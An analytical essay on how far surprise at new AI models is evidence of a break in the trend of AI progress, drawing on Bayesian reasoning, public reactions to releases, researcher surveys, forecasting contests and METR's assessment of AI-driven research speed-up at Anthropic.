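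He gives several examples of this. He had already spoken to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but his feelings shifted when a somewhat smarter AI answered him in a very human voice. Later he saw a paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated world resembling The Sims, where they held a Valentine's Day party. At a gut level, he became more inclined to think that humans also live in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would see an experiment like that, and a friend had predicted much the same thing to him months before. If he had put the probability at 95%, the surprisal would have been 0.07 bits.

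Carlsmith takes a phrase from Trevor Levin, to whom he had described this, and calls the skill of recognising it "noticing your non-confusion". A confused person finds that the world doesn't match what they believed. Someone who notices their non-confusion finds that it does match, and that they already had the information but their gut was failing to use it. He compares this to young men who go to war. Some of them, if asked beforehand, would have said that the trenches would be very unpleasant and that they would probably watch friends die. They are still shocked when it happens. In his other main example, a doctor shows a patient the scans, and the patient, who always knew that death would come, seems to learn it afresh. (That case is less clean, since the scans also carry real news about when.)

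This fits the psychological model of surprise, in which the feeling depends on the belief active at the time. When people open a chat window, they may not have in mind a belief they would endorse on reflection.

The diagnosis depends on memory, though, and people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they saw something coming. "I expected fast progress" is also vague enough to fit nearly any good model. Carlsmith may well be right about himself, but he had expected speed "in the abstract". Only a dated, numerical forecast could show whether GPT-4 was about as good as he had expected or much better.

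### What astonishment is evidence of

If Carlsmith's account of himself is right, his astonishment shows that his intuitions had fallen behind what he knew. It is also evidence of a broken trend only to the extent that a break would have been more likely to astonish him than a continuation. Someone whose intuitions had never caught up with the trend would have been startled even by an ordinary continuation of it. If such a person is astonished by 80% of on-trend models and 90% of models that break the trend, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, and their astonishment raises a 10% probability of a break to 11%.

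Carlsmith accepts that feelings sometimes carry information that explicit models leave out, and he says the gut can be smarter than the head. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. On things like "superintelligence", he generally trusts the self who sees them up close over the self who considers them from a distance. His counterexample is someone with a phobia of flying, who will feel on the plane that a crash is far more likely. They shouldn't revise their estimate now to match, because they will have learned nothing about the plane.

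So it matters whether being up close provides new information, and with AI it plausibly can. Some benchmarks are saturated, and many abilities people care about have no benchmark. Someone who gives every new model the same awkward tasks from their own work might notice that one has become good at something the published scores miss. Carlsmith supports this with an analogy rather than a measurement, but METR relies on something similar when its staff judge AI-designed evaluations against a fixed bar.

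The feeling is most likely to carry that sort of information when the person has recently used the previous models on the same tasks, can say what the new model does that the earlier ones couldn't, and has been disappointed by other releases. Carlsmith makes a version of the last point when he says that "Yes requires the possibility of no". Once the person has named the ability, other people can test for it, and the test results are better evidence than the astonishment.

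Even a real discovery of this kind may not mean the trend has broken. Steady progress can look like a leap to someone watching a single job, just as it can on a single benchmark. To show that the trend had broken, we would need to know how earlier models did on that job and how quickly they were improving.

A lack of surprise is also poor evidence that a trend has held. Carlsmith observes that people sometimes have surprisingly little gut reaction to AI abilities they once expected to find frightening, partly because the abilities arrive in the middle of ordinary life. People also get used to things quickly, so if the rate of progress doubled and the extra gains came in small monthly releases, there might never be a day when anyone felt surprised.

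### What a person must have believed beforehand

Bayesian surprise is the only one of the three that compares hypotheses, so it is the most relevant to whether a trend broke, but only if the hypotheses are about the trend.

Suppose the generalist who gave 10% to a horizon between 10 and 14 hours had thought it 80% likely that progress was slowing and 20% likely that the old trend was holding. He gave that result a 2.5% chance if progress was slowing and a 40% chance if the trend was holding. When the horizon comes in at 12 hours, his probabilities swap, to 20% for a slowdown and 80% for the old trend. That is a surprise of 1.2 wows, more than the analyst had when her score landed above the interval. His surprise is large and rational, but the result has made him much more confident that the trend is intact.

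A person's change of belief points to a break only if they had forecast what would happen if the trend held, and that forecast matched the extrapolation, with realistic noise. They also need some idea of what a broken trend would produce. Modirshanechi and colleagues make this second requirement explicit. They argue that detecting an abrupt change requires measuring both how unexpected an observation is under one's current beliefs and how much more expected it would be after a change. They call the ratio of the two probabilities the Bayes Factor surprise. For a trend, this is the likelihood ratio of a break, which in the analyst's case is 50% divided by 5%, or 10.

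That ratio also separates the strength of the evidence from what a person believed before seeing it. If three people agree on a ratio of 10 but begin with a 1%, 10% and 50% probability of a break, they end at 9%, 53% and 91%. Their Bayesian surprises are 0.18, 0.82 and 0.56 wows, so the person who began at 10% changes most, even though all three saw the same evidence.

Someone who assigns a break zero probability can't learn of one, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. A milder version of this problem can affect people who have followed a trend carefully for years. Baldi shows that in simple cases Bayesian surprise shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations so far, and *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) calls this growing "posterior stubbornness" the measure's main weakness. After many points on one line, another point barely moves the line, even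 if the world has changed. The model that Modirshanechi and colleagues use avoids this by assigning the same probability of an abrupt change at every step. A trend tracker who wants to notice a break likewise has to give one a probability of a few per cent before each release, however long the trend has held.

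## What the public's astonishment tracks

Most people have no precise forecast of AI progress, so their astonishment usually has some cause other than a missed forecast. A release can set a new record on measures of progress, but it can also make an existing ability free, easier to use or famous. These changes often happen together, so it is hard to tell which one people are reacting to. Several releases between 2022 and 2025 made some of these changes without the others.

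### ChatGPT

Ajeya (2023) recalls in *Language models surprised us* that press coverage of ChatGPT used words like "breathtaking", "dazzling" and "astounding". OpenAI (2022) had announced it more modestly, as a conversational model made from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year, and offered it for free while collecting feedback.

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who worked on it. Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build models into their own software. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from the earlier models on standard benchmarks but was "more accessible and usable". OpenAI had trained it on conversations, so it could take follow-up questions and was better at working out what a user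 wanted.

In the same week that it released ChatGPT on a free web page, OpenAI gave developers a related new GPT-3.5 model called text-davinci-003. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reports that text-davinci-003 handled more complex instructions than its predecessors. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months later, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*.

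OpenAI's own staff didn't expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Some had thought that a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Schulman expected it to gain a following, but a much smaller one. These people knew how capable the model was and still didn't predict the public's reaction, which suggests that the reaction depended heavily on something other than capability.

People were responding to ChatGPT as a capable model that was also free and easy to talk to. A chat window alone wasn't enough, since Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier. People who had seen the technology before then had already been amazed by it. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) says that GPT-3 "made jaws drop" in 2020.

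None of this proves that the model behind ChatGPT was on trend. Epoch AI has no ECI score for it. The nearest score is 113 (90% interval 105 to 118), for a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the index has too few early models to establish the trend before then. But if there was a leap in 2022, it had happened by the time the models reached the API, many months before the public reacted to it.

### DeepSeek-R1

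On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that few people in the West had heard of the company six months before, and that its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT by 27 January. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 17%.

Much of the amazement was about cost. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and reported that training V3 took 2,788,000 hours of chip time. At an estimated $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, as Gregory Allen explained in testimony to a US House committee. Many people compared this with the billions that American companies were spending.

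Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's training cost was roughly what past progress predicted. He first objected to comparing billions of dollars with DeepSeek's $6 million, because the billions pay for a whole company's research and the $6 million pays for one training run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considers the better model, cost "a few $10M's" to train.

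His second point is that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. The American models in the comparison were about a year old, so matching them should have cost about a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse, which he estimates should have halved the cost again, so a model that cost an eighth as much would have been on trend.

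The conclusion depends on how fast training costs are assumed to fall. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, say, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is less than the factor of eight that Amodei expects. But in 2020 his own team estimated that better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate V3 should have been 3.4 times cheaper, which would put DeepSeek almost a year ahead of the trend. Amodei prefers the higher rate because the old estimate leaves out better hardware and he thinks progress has sped up since. But an outsider has to rely on his guess about the rate and on a training cost that he declined to give exactly.

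Others objected that Dario Amodei had an interest in the answer. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on Hugging Face, describes his essay as playing down DeepSeek's technology before arguing for limits on chip exports to China. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under a copy of the essay, titled *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked why he had said so little about R1-Zero. This related model learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first studying worked examples, and the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered it much more important than R1. The objection is fair, but R1-Zero probably isn't why millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's app.

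Amodei thinks V3, released about a month before R1, was the real innovation and should have got the attention. He suggests R1 got it partly because it let users watch the model reason, and because the company was Chinese. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that many of the people reacting hadn't been following the technology and had "missed many of the previous steps".

The investors who sold Nvidia's shares were making a judgement about future demand for chips. That could have been right or wrong whether or not AI capability had left its trend. (Amodei called the fall "baffling", because he expects companies to spend any savings on training better models.)

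### The reasoning models that came first

R1 did much the same thing as OpenAI's o1, and its ECI score was three points lower. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models four months before R1, and measured progress sped up with those earlier models.

| Release | ECI | Compared with the best earlier score | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | +6.6 | Modest |
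| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | +6.0 | Modest |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | −3.0 | Worldwide sensation |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | +2.5 | Widespread disappointment |

The reaction to OpenAI's reasoning models was modest only compared with the reaction to R1. They excited people in the industry but did not cause a crash in chip shares or a rush of new users. OpenAI charged for access to them and hid most of their reasoning, while DeepSeek gave R1 away and showed its reasoning.

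A more generous reading is that the public did notice the break, but only once it could try a reasoning model for free. Someone who had never used o1 would have been right to think R1 was far better than the chatbots of the previous summer. Their astonishment would be evidence of a real change, but anyone relying on it would get the date wrong and credit the wrong company.

### GPT-5

GPT-5, by contrast, disappointed many users and commentators when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and some concluded that progress was stalling. The ECI gives little support for that conclusion. Starting from o1 and adding 14 points a year gives 151.6 for that date, so GPT-5's score of 150 was about six weeks behind the trend, well within the noise.

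GPT-5's time horizon was a little less reassuring, at 2 hours 17 minutes compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 in April. That is a doubling time of roughly six months, which is close to the average since 2019 but longer than the doubling time since 2024. Someone extrapolating the faster pace would have expected about three hours. Estimates for single models are too uncertain for this miss to be strong evidence of a slowdown.

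People were probably disappointed in GPT-5 partly because they had already used models nearly as good. It was 24 points above the GPT-4 of March 2023, but OpenAI had already released most of that gain in o1, o3 and o3-pro. For anyone who had kept up with those releases, GPT-5 added only the last 2.5 points. The name probably raised hopes too. GPT-4 was about 13 points above the version of GPT-3.5 in Epoch AI's data, and anyone who expected "5" to bring another gain of that size would have been disappointed.

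A gain can also be invisible in everyday use. Under the ECI's formula, with a slope of 0.2, o3-pro would succeed on a request of difficulty 125 about 98.9% of the time, and GPT-5 99.3%. In *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI claimed better answers to health questions and more reliable unrhymed verse, but most users weren't well placed to notice either.

### Underestimating compound growth

ChatGPT and R1 reached many people who had missed the earlier steps. Seeing every step might have helped them less than expected, because people are bad at judging quantities that grow by a constant percentage. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Stango and Zinman, who call exponential growth bias "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively".

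In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria had people extend a series that was growing exponentially, and 90% of them gave less than half the correct value. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, by Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), describes the pattern with a formula. If the true series is $y = e^{bx}$, the typical answer is

$$y = \alpha e^{\beta b x}$$

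where $\alpha$ is about 1 and $\beta$ is typically below 0.2. People see that the series is growing but use less than a fifth of the exponent. After ten doublings a quantity is 1,024 times its starting size, and a person with $\beta = 0.2$ expects two doublings, or four times. As the paper's title says, longer series didn't help.

These people may not have been wrong about the mathematics, since real-world growth usually slows eventually and nobody had told them that this series wouldn't. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, avoided this problem by stating the growth rule. In March 2020 they asked 227 Swiss university students, none in science or engineering, to imagine a country with 974 cases of a disease and guess the number after 30 days. One group read the daily growth rate and the other the equivalent doubling time.

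| Growth | Correct answer | Median guess from the growth rate | Median guess from the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |

With fast growth, 90% of the first group and 67% of the second guessed too low. More than 80% of each group thought that most participants would underestimate, so the students knew about the bias, at least in other people. The median guess of 15,000 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.4, and the guess of 256,000 to about 0.8. METR therefore helps its readers by reporting doubling times.

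People also misremember growth they have lived through. Lammers and colleagues, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), asked participants to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7% on average. Someone who remembers AI's recent past this way will overestimate earlier models and underestimate the progress since.

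Showing the data as a straight line should help people extend the trend. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. Readers of METR's logarithmic chart have this easier task, but they still have to convert the height of the line back into hours.

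The bias can make a steady trend astonishing year after year. Suppose that time horizons grow 6.9-fold a year, METR's rate since 2023 on its newer tasks, and that an observer has a $\beta$ of 0.4. If the horizon is one hour today, she expects 2.2 hours next year and sees 6.9. She accepts the new figure, expects 15 hours the year after, and sees 48. Both times, the actual horizon is 3.2 times what she expected. She could be equally astonished every year for as long as the trend lasted, and her astonishment would not be evidence of a break.

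Exponential growth bias can't explain every reaction. It makes people expect too little, so a release that simply continues the trend should please them, but GPT-5 didn't. The hopes attached to GPT-5 seem to have outweighed any tendency to underestimate growth.

### When a system becomes useful

The best reason to take the public seriously is that people notice when a tool starts to be worth using, and benchmarks can miss this. Leike made a version of this argument about ChatGPT. He said that although it wasn't a fundamentally more capable model, OpenAI had brought it closer to what people want from it. He called this "amazing progress" and thought people were recognising it.

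A tool can become worth using suddenly even if its ability improves steadily. Suppose that a job takes $T$ minutes by hand, and that asking an AI and checking its answer takes $c$ minutes. If the AI succeeds with probability $p$ and the person does the job by hand whenever it fails, the expected time with the AI is $c + (1-p)T$. This is less than $T$ only if

$$p > \frac{c}{T}$$

If asking an AI to do a ten-minute job and checking its answer takes six minutes, the AI must succeed more than 60% of the time to save time on average. For a job with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, the ECI's formula gives that success rate at a capability of about 142. A model at 141 would waste half a minute per job on average, and a model at 143 would save about as much. If the trend continues at 14 points a year, those two models would arrive less than two months apart.

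A better interface can cross the same threshold without any gain in capability. If a chat window cuts the time spent asking and checking from six minutes to three, the AI only has to succeed 30% of the time, which takes a capability of about 136. The interface then has the same effect as a six-point gain on the index, or a year of progress at the rate of the older, non-reasoning models. Something like this may have happened with ChatGPT, though nobody has measured the time saved.

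Employers and teachers have good reason to care about these thresholds, since their work changes when people start using a tool. Continued use is better evidence of that change than first-day amazement. ChatGPT was getting roughly 5 million visits a day two months after its release, when the novelty had had some time to wear off.

When AI becomes useful for a task depends on how hard the task is as well as on how fast AI is improving. Many everyday writing tasks, such as emails and school essays, are probably about equally hard. If so, a steadily improving model would become useful for most of them within the same few months, and millions of people would be astonished at about the same time.

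## What researchers expected and what surprised them

One of the main reasons to discount the public's surprise is that people can mistake a new chat interface for a new model. People who build AI systems don't make that mistake, but their surprise is evidence of a broken trend only if they had expected the trend to continue. Few researchers write their expectations down, and the best record of them comes from surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016.

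### Four surveys

Katja Grace and her team at AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the last round 21 months later, in September 2026. Each time they wrote to researchers who had published in leading venues. These were two conferences at first, and five conferences and a journal from 2023. To avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions, the team pays respondents, sends many reminders and describes the topic vaguely in the invitation, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end.

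The main question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is about "high-level machine intelligence", which the paper defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance by | Years away |
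|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

The dates are those in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round.

Researchers made their largest revision, of twelve years, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The clearest change of rate in Epoch AI's data came about a year later, with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Three months after that, researchers moved their date by only five more years. The larger revision is therefore not good evidence that the trend had broken.

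Epoch AI's index has too few models from before 2023 to rule out an earlier break. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 may also explain part of the revision. Still, the timing fits a simpler explanation, that many researchers realized in 2023 that they had been underestimating language models for some time.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be "fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than humans. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, so this date should be no later than the date for all tasks, but researchers put it decades later. In 2023 they gave 2047 for all tasks and, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2116 for all occupations. In December 2024 they gave 2042 and 2098.

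Different people answered the "every task" and "all occupations" versions of the question, so probably few contradicted themselves outright. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the 56-year gap between their answers in the latest round comes from how the question was asked. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of an abstract machine, while "all occupations" makes them think of plumbers and surgeons.

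A smaller change of wording also has a large effect. Some respondents give the probability that the machines will exist in, say, 10, 20 and 40 years, while others give the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups are describing the same curve. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 and found that the second form gave timelines 57% shorter. At that ratio, a group that would answer 50 years to the first question would answer about 21 to the second.

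Researchers whose answers change this much with the wording don't have expectations precise enough for a new model to contradict. The shift in their forecast from 2059 to 2047 does show that they now expect faster progress, since AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions both times, but not how far any model was from the extrapolated trend. Grace herself says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

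Researchers' forecasts seem to track the evidence better when the questions are concrete. In 2016, respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059. In 2019, respondents said 2034, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain the change. Over the same three years, the forecast date for human-level machine intelligence barely moved, from 2058 to 2060 by their method of averaging. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

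### Language came early and robots came late

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which included 32 narrower milestones, such as writing simple programs or beating people at particular games. According to Ajeya, these forecasts were reasonably well calibrated as a set, but progress was consistently slower than researchers expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. Researchers expected AI to write Python code for a sorting algorithm such as quicksort in about 2026, and it did so in 2021.

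This pattern makes it harder to learn from reports of surprise. Researchers were wrong in both directions, but when they were too optimistic about robots, for example about folding laundry, there was no memorable moment to report. Someone who counts only reports of surprise will conclude that AI keeps beating expectations, even though the 2016 forecasts were about right on average.

The researchers forecast less accurately in the 2022 round, which took place a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They expected it would take years for AI to write an essay for a high-school history class or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. Ajeya judges that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

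Some respondents may have misjudged existing AI capabilities as well as future progress. Developers had already been using the models behind ChatGPT for months when the survey went out. Those models may not have met the exact milestones, but they were probably closer to them than researchers realised. If someone believes a capability is years away when it has nearly arrived, its demonstration will look like a leap even if progress has been smooth.

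A professional could be so far behind because AI is a large field. A specialist in robot control or the theory of learning algorithms had no particular reason to test the newest language model in the summer of 2022, so her knowledge of language models was closer to the public's than to that of the people training them.

### What Bengio and Hofstadter had expected

In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI researchers, told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT". Ajeya quotes this as evidence that experts didn't see the progress coming, and it is good evidence of that. But she doesn't give an earlier forecast of his, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT was far above the trend or Bengio had expected something below it.

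In a 2023 interview, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he had once felt "it would be hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind" appeared. He described goals he had thought unreachable "toppling" and said that the accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard". Someone who expected centuries would have been astonished whether new models continued the trend of the 2010s or broke it, so his surprise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence that the trend broke.

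Hofstadter had also been wrong about chess. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Yet chess ratings are among the smoothest trends AI Impacts studied. His guess came from a theory about what chess requires, and that theory could be badly wrong without any break in the ratings trend.

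Academic habits also kept forecasts low. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) includes a first-hand account by an academic AI researcher, who explains that the field had earned a bad reputation during the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Academics responded by valuing rigorous results and avoiding predictions. This caution was a reasonable professional norm, but it meant that many of them had no extrapolation in mind. According to the same account, researchers now struggle to name a concrete task that AI surely won't do soon, yet some who expect it to surpass people at everything "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Carlsmith's gap between head and gut appears among professionals too.

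### The MATH benchmark

One group of researchers did write down a trend. In early 2021 Dan Hendrycks, then a graduate student, and his colleagues released MATH, a benchmark of problems from American high-school competitions. The best model solved about 7%. They observed that "accuracy is increasing very slowly with model size", and concluded that if this trend continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. In June 2022 Google reported that its Minerva model solved 50%. Skilled forecasters in a contest to predict scores on the benchmark were also wrong by a wide margin.

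The statement described how accuracy rose with size when everything else was held fixed. Minerva was a very large model, but Google had also trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, prompted it to write out its working, and taken the most common answer from many attempts. The researchers were arguably right that size alone would not be enough. They may have been wrong about how long the other improvements would take, although they never gave a date.

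The slow rise was also a poor guide because scores climb slowly near the bottom of an S-curve. A small rise in capability increases the score in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current score. This factor is 0.065 at 7% and 0.25 at 50%, so the same rise in capability adds almost four times as much to the score at 50% as at 7%.

Some of the jump came from the way researchers publish. The best published result stayed at about 7% until Minerva, but Google's paper mentioned an unpublished result of around 20%. Someone who knew about that result would have seen two smaller jumps instead of the single one outsiders saw. The benchmark may also have been easier than it looked. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Ajeya's post, found that many of the benchmark's problems require little more than a standard method. The university students used as a human comparison had one hour to solve 20 problems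 without a calculator.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor who ran the contest, said in 2021 that he wasn't sure even the top of his range for 2025 would have included 50% on MATH. Minerva reached that score three years early. In mid-2022 he published new forecasts for the following year, and the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range. Writing down a range made his first miss informative, and he corrected his forecasts within a year.

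### People inside the laboratories

The surveys probably under-represent the staff of the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts draws on. Their views are very different from those of most people. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, compared with 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current job by then.

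If someone with expectations this high is astonished by a new model, their astonishment deserves more weight than Hofstadter's, because an ordinary continuation of the trend would be less likely to astonish them. Laboratory staff also see models months before anyone else. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, it estimated that its own progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR's later estimate of 1.9 is higher because, as Infobae explains, it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Even an outsider who had tracked every public release would have lacked the data on those models.

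Insiders are on weaker ground when they report how much faster they feel. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with an earlier model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person working faster doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. If AI made half of a company's research 12 times faster and left the other half alone, the whole would go only

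$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast. So a poll result of 12 and a measured speed-up of just under 2 could both be honest, but only one of them describes the trend.

Technical workers elsewhere also reported large gains in a survey by METR (2026). The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased 1.4 to 2 times. METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report that February, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

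Staff also have motives to report surprise. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when METR published its assessment, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes, and investors tend to like fast progress. Other staff want governments to act, and alarming news helps their case.

So far, incentives don't seem to have made company leaders' forecasts worse than everyone else's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. He found that AI experts had underestimated progress, while company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. By his estimate, what the leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. The comparison relies on one writer's selection of forecasts from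 a period of fast progress, which favours optimists.

Amodei's claims are the hardest to separate from his position because he runs the company whose speed he is describing. In September 2026, he spoke of "drastically faster" progress and called on the industry to slow down. That month, Anthropic said it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

Both statements can be true, because Amodei's gives no number and Anthropic's is a test with several conditions. If a company's models improved 1.8 times as fast for a few months, partly because of AI and partly because it hired more people, the company would fail that test, but its chief executive could still think things were moving drastically faster. Anthropic's published estimate at the time was in that region. According to thezvi, the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 that September gave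 a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR's figures from November give a similar result. It estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions add up, AI added $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ times the earlier speed, a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. That is below two, though the top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, would give about 2.4. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and wrote *Language models surprised us*, thought on reading the assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The disagreement is about whether an uncertain number is above or below a threshold. Anthropic has some reason to prefer a number below it, because crossing a safety threshold can bring new obligations, while a chief executive arguing for a slowdown has reason to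 stress the speed.

### When outsiders look inside

METR's staff were surprised by what they found at Anthropic. Their surprise is some of the most informative in this record because they measure AI progress professionally, were not selling anything, and had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. The bottom of METR's 95% interval was 1.5. Unlike Hofstadter's expectation, Greenblatt's was close enough to the old trend that an ordinary result would not have contradicted it.

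However, how far off Greenblatt was depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across its analyses of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Greenblatt would have been nearly right if the figure were 1.4.

Most readers have to rely on METR's reaction to judge whether the trend has broken, because they will never see much of the data behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly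 how much". One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), agreed that the debate needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

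## How forecasters have been surprised

Forecasters leave a better record of their expectations than most researchers do. When a result surprises a forecaster, anyone can look up their dated forecast and see how far off it was.

### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt's research group, which had helped make the MATH benchmark, opened its contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. Most participants were generalists. Such platforms typically use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters earn the most on average by stating exactly what they believe. One such rule deducts the surprisal, so a forecaster loses 4.3 points if they gave 5% to what happened and 1 point if they gave 50%.

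In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt describes the results of a contest to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
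| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The last two results fell within the range that the forecasters considered possible, but the MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of their forecasts. According to Ajeya, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

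Percentage points are a poor way to compare these misses, because benchmark scores follow an S-curve. The ECI's formula suggests a better scale, the logarithm of the odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing the gain that happened by the gain that forecasters expected, both on this scale, gives a rough idea of how much faster progress was than they thought. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their forecasts, so the ratio is

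$$\frac{0.01-(-2.60)}{-1.93-(-2.60)} \approx 3.9$$

For MMLU, which started at 44%, it is 1.9. A ratio of 1 would mean that they had judged the speed correctly.

The MATH figure depended partly on when Google published its Minerva paper. Ajeya dates the paper to 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline, and Steinhardt says the result came out on the day of the deadline. If Google had published a week later, the best published score at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecasts would have been slightly too optimistic.

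Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who published his own predictions, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI, which used software without this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that models would pass 50% on MATH by 2026.

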